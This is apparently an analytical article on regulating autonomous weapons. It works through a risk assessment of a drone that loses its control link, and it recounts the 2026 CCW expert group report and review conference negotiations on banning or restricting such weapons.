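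The Ministry of Defence's progress report *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the work as "at a formative stage". Every part of the ministry that reported said a shortage of qualified people was the most significant challenge. Turning the general policy into guidance for particular uses was still an "ongoing task". The report does not name any weapon that an assessment has stopped or changed.

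### An assessment of a drone that may lose its link

Suppose an army wants a drone that normally attacks only what its operator selects, but that may find and attack a tank by itself if jamming cuts the link. The army plans 200 flights over farmland near the front and expects to lose the link on 120 of them. A short assessment might look like this.

| Question | Draft answer | What the assessor should check |
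|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed? | Farmers, drivers, medics and surrendering soldiers in the search area, and anyone under the route home | How recently someone surveyed the area, and when people use its roads |
| Which limits apply? | Tanks only, in a square two kilometres wide, for 15 minutes after the link fails; one strike, with nothing else in the blast radius | Whether the drone can keep to the square while the enemy is jamming it |
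| What is the fallback? | Circle for two minutes, then search; if unsure, return and make the warhead safe | Trials in which testers cut the link at different moments |
| What does it log? | Images, position, time, software version and the software's confidence in each target | Whether the record survives an attack |
| Who can refuse approval? | The legal reviewer, the head of testing, and an official outside the unit that wants the drone | Whether the unit can launch without their signatures |

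The area limit needs the most work. The jamming that cuts the drone's link may also block satellite navigation, so the drone could lose track of the square just when the square becomes the main protection for people outside it. Suppose it then estimates its position from its speed and direction, with an error of 2 per cent of the distance flown. In 15 minutes at 20 metres a second it covers 18 kilometres, and the error grows to 360 metres. To be sure of staying inside the square, it would have to keep its targets at least 360 metres from every edge, which leaves about 1.6 square kilometres instead of four. The army could also shorten the search, or make the drone return as soon as it loses satellite navigation.

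A drone that dives into a tank destroys the recorder holding its log, and it can't transmit the pictures through the jamming. The army would mostly recover logs from drones that didn't attack, which are the least useful for finding wrong strikes.

One solution is to fly unarmed drones with the same software over the same ground, cut their links, and record what they would have attacked. Such flights endanger fewer people than armed ones and test the software against real mud, smoke and enemy camouflage. After 300 flights without a wrong choice, the upper bound on the rate of wrong choices would be 1 per cent, in conditions much closer to those of the planned attacks. If all 120 drones that lose their links attack something, the army still could not rule out an average of 1.2 wrong strikes. The assessor should report that number so that whoever approves the drone has to decide whether it is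 acceptable.

The rest of the assessment can affect the decision because the people in the refusal row can reject the drone. The Lieber Institute article argues that if lawyers find the normal use of a weapon unlawful, their advice should override any advice in favour of using it. Even if they find it lawful, other officials can still refuse it for technical or ethical reasons. In the United States, the officials who conduct the senior review could refuse this drone. None of the people in the row represents the farmers, who would be hard to consult without revealing the plan. An official responsible for civilian protection could at least argue their case.

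Given these answers, an assessor could reasonably approve the drone for use against tanks in this farmland once the unarmed flights are complete. The approval should not extend to lorries or to the nearest village, because neither the tests nor the survey would cover them.

### Is it only paperwork?

Critics of assessments can point out that the ministry that wants the weapon usually assesses it, and that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the work. A team that has spent years and millions on a drone also has a strong reason to find the remaining risk acceptable. The British progress report quotes the Army as saying that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic". That is a fair concern when soldiers need equipment quickly, but it could also become an excuse for skipping difficult questions.

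Outside assessors would be more independent. But Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, find that supply and demand for their services are both limited. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which designs and tries out a method for outside assessors, also identifies weak incentives and scarce resources as obstacles.

The best reply to the critics is that an assessment can change the design if it happens early enough. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* suggests that when resources are short, assurance may be most valuable at an early stage. Adding a safe return mode to a drone is easy before it is built but expensive once a thousand are finished. During design, though, nobody knows where the army will use the drone or how the enemy will try to deceive it. Off-the-loop weapons therefore need another check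 shortly before launch, when those facts are clearer but there is more pressure to approve.

Investigators can also compare a written assessment with what later happened. If it specifies that the drone will attack only tanks inside a certain square, a burnt-out bus two kilometres away is evidence of a fault in the drone or the assessment. A vague statement such as "appropriate safeguards are in place" is less useful because it is consistent with almost any outcome.

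The critics are probably right about many assessments, and governments have published too little to prove them wrong. States could publish how many weapons they have refused to approve without revealing how any weapon works, and that number would be useful evidence. A low number would be ambiguous, since good early advice may stop bad projects before the final decision. But if a state has approved every autonomous weapon it assessed without changing any of them, its assessments have probably made little difference.

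## What have states agreed internationally?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In November 2026 its members agreed to write "an instrument" on these weapons by 2028, but left open whether it will be legally binding.

### A convention that any member can block

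Most of the CCW's rules about weapons are in separate protocols, each on a type of weapon. Amended Protocol II, for example, covers mines and booby traps. A protocol binds only the states that join it. People who want a new protocol often cite the one on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before any army had used such a weapon in war.

Members decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single state objects. Consensus keeps the main military powers in the talks, because other states cannot outvote them. It also gives the state least willing to accept a rule the most influence over its wording.

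Members held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles. From 2024 to 2026 the group met formally for 30 days to work on a draft text, which its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

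### Prohibit some weapons, restrict the rest

The draft would ban some autonomous weapons and limit how armies may use the others. The main dispute is over what to ban. A cautious ban would cover only weapons that no army could use lawfully anyway. Such a ban might make the law clearer but would add little to it.

The ICRC wants new prohibitions. Since 2021 it has recommended that states:

- ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain
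- ban autonomous weapons that target people
- limit all others by type of target, area, duration, scale and situation, and make sure a person can supervise them and switch them off in time

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes exact wording for two of these rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships.

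The ICRC supports the ban on targeting people partly because of the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary, and that criminals or armed groups might acquire them. It wants to restrict targets because a civilian bus, for example, may carry soldiers in the morning but be back in ordinary service by the time a weapon reaches it.

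Read strictly, the target restriction would forbid a gun from automatically shooting down many of the drones that attack soldiers. These drones are civilian models with explosives attached, so they are arguably military objectives by use rather than by nature. Negotiators could fix this with an exception for objects attacking the place the gun protects.

### What the expert group agreed

The group adopted its non-binding final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the report as "significantly watered down" but still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

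The report covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack decide the specific target and the time. According to an automatic UN transcript, in den Bosch explained his understanding of this wording just before the group adopted it. He took the test to be what a system can do, not what its designers meant it for. On his reading, as in the US directive, people have chosen a specific target if they pick a particular formation of tanks, but not if they pick only a category such as "tanks", so a weapon that selects among tanks by itself is covered.

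According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can exercise control indirectly beforehand. The 2026 report accepts indirect control. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises the report's main measures. Before use, states should set suitable limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of the operation. They should also guard against automation bias and keep the weapon under a responsible human chain of command. During use, people should be able to stop or deactivate the weapon where feasible.

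Turkey stated for the record that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct human control. This interpretation doesn't bind other states, but it fits the wording.

Some stricter provisions were dropped before the group adopted its report. Earlier versions had restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. A later draft would have allowed only a human to change a weapon's targets and mission parameters, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). After the group adopted the report, states held a preparatory meeting for the November conference, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes. France listed limits on a system changing its own mission parameters among the missing elements. Austria complained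 that a few delegations had brought in last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

The loss of the rule on mission parameters is serious for weapons that nobody can contact. A drone that a commander sends to search four square kilometres for 15 minutes should not be able to extend the search by itself because it has found nothing. A commander can still forbid this, but the report no longer requires it.

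### The text applied to two weapons

The table shows how the September text, and then the ICRC's two additions, would apply to a drone that has lost its link, a ship's gun, and the weapons reported at Zaporizhzhia and Bakhmut. The verdicts are judgments, since no authority has ruled on any of these cases.

| Weapon | September 2026 text | With the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that loses its link and continues to the tank its operator marked | Probably not covered, because a person chose the target and the time | Probably not covered |
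| Drone that loses its link and searches for any tank | Acceptable with suitable limits | Acceptable, since tanks are military by nature |
| Drone without an antenna that looks for propane tanks | No specific ban, though existing law forbids most such attacks | Banned |
| Drones that attack everyone in an area | No specific ban, though existing law may forbid the attack | Banned |
| Ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles | Acceptable with suitable limits | Acceptable |
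| Ship's gun that fires automatically at speedboats | Acceptable with suitable limits | Banned unless the boats are military by nature |

Most of the control over the drone searching for tanks has to come before launch, through the pre-set limits. Once an enemy has jammed the link, nobody can deactivate the drone, so the army is excused under the words "where feasible". The drone without an antenna is harder to excuse, because its designers could have fitted one. If lawyers judge feasibility at the moment of the attack, a state can escape the duty by leaving out the means of stopping the weapon. It is better to judge feasibility at the design stage, because the state then has to explain why it left them out, but states would need to specify this in a future instrument.

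The text covers the ship's gun in automatic mode, even though the gun is defensive, because a weapon's purpose doesn't affect whether it is covered. It doesn't cover the gun in manual mode, where a sailor decides what to shoot and when. The crew can meet the requirement for limits through the gun's settings. They can also switch the gun off, but the report, as summarised, sets no minimum time for a person to intervene, so a gun could comply even if its operator is off the loop in practice.

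### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years. Before the seventh opened on 16 November 2026, they received competing proposals for the expert group's next task. 日本時事新聞 compares those proposals with the final decision.

| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
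| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 members' meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 members' meeting | 15 days a year |
| Final decision | An instrument whose legal nature is undecided | Report to the 2028 members' meeting | 10 days a year |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal for a protocol was weakened. A clear majority backed it early in the week, but by Thursday evening delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The draft now had "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

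On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know what that term meant. That night the supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

At about two on Saturday morning, the draft text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

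Løvold openly favours a treaty, and much of this happened in private, so his account of who objected to which word is less certain than the sequence of drafts. The adopted final document, as 日本時事新聞 reports it, names no objecting state, but it does confirm that the decision omits the word "negotiate" and that members could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure.

The official decision has more content than Løvold's phrase "no clear content" suggests. The instrument is to set out which principles and requirements of the law of war apply to these weapons and how states can carry them out. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. In its report, the group will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The next session begins on 1 March 2027.

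Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the decision a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". In 2021 the group's task was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 it became to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The word "elaborate" is therefore not new, but the group must now write the instrument itself. This is real progress, though small for five years, and a non-binding document would fulfil the mandate.

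### Is existing law enough?

Supporters of a treaty can point to questions that existing law leaves unsettled, such as whether the launch of a weapon counts as the attack or each engagement counts as a separate one. Until states settle such questions together, each army can choose the answer that suits its weapons. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches" that could undermine the law. Supporters also argue that more discussion will not produce agreement. The seven states behind the one-year proposal wanted negotiators to deal with the remaining disputes while drafting a protocol, instead of debating them all again first.

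Russia holds that the law of war already applies fully to these weapons and that nobody has made a convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that humans must keep control, but wants each state to decide how. The United States argued before the conference that a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology and military practice change, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians.

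The American argument about revision is persuasive for technical matters such as test methods, which may be out of date within a few years, but weaker for a ban on targeting people, which depends much less on current technology. Switzerland has said it is open to combining binding rules with political commitments, which would let states use each for the matters it suits best.

The claim that existing law is enough is harder to reconcile with what its defenders want the group to do. In September the United States, one of those defenders, said the group needed more time on how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons. A state can consistently think the law is complete but needs explaining. Still, soldiers and weapon reviewers need the explanation now, and any government could ignore a non-binding one.

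The best argument against pressing ahead is that a protocol Russia, the United States and Israel refused to sign would restrict only the states that accepted it. 日本時事新聞 applies this argument to Japan, whose neighbours Russia and North Korea oppose negotiations. Japan's government has argued that effective rules require states with advanced technology to take part. India told the September meeting that states face "different security realities".

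These objections are good reasons to want the major powers to join a treaty, but they don't show that those powers will ever agree to one. If they never do, waiting for them means having no treaty.

### Ways round the veto

Counts of support vary with what they measure. At the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots recorded 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Its worldwide total is 130, with only about a dozen states opposed (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). With either level of support, a body that voted by majority could have begun negotiations.

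The UN General Assembly votes by majority. On 29 October 2026, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a draft resolution calling on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. Such a resolution cannot force the CCW to act, and voting for it does not commit a state to sign a treaty.

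The Assembly could also start negotiations of its own, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

A group of willing states could instead negotiate outside the UN. Canada led such talks on anti-personnel mines and Norway on cluster munitions, after talks in the CCW had failed to ban either. Both efforts led to treaties within about two years, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the drone at Zaporizhzhia. It could still affect companies and buyers in the states that joined, and make it harder for allies to use such weapons from those states' territory.

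South Africa wanted a clear negotiating mandate in November, but warned that moving the talks out of the CCW would deepen divisions. Russia also called other forums counterproductive, but its objection is less persuasive because it has used the CCW's consensus rule to prevent negotiations there.

Panama has suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a conference to consider a new protocol. This might get around a veto on starting talks. But the article requires states to adopt a protocol the same way they adopted the convention, by consensus, so a state could probably still veto the protocol itself.

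The United States and China have also discussed military AI directly. In November 2026, Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, but it does not appear in any written statement released after the talks between Trump and Xi. Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was firmer in that both governments put it in writing.

Even a written commitment to keep humans "involved" would only weakly limit off-the-loop weapons, because an officer who only launches one could count as involved.
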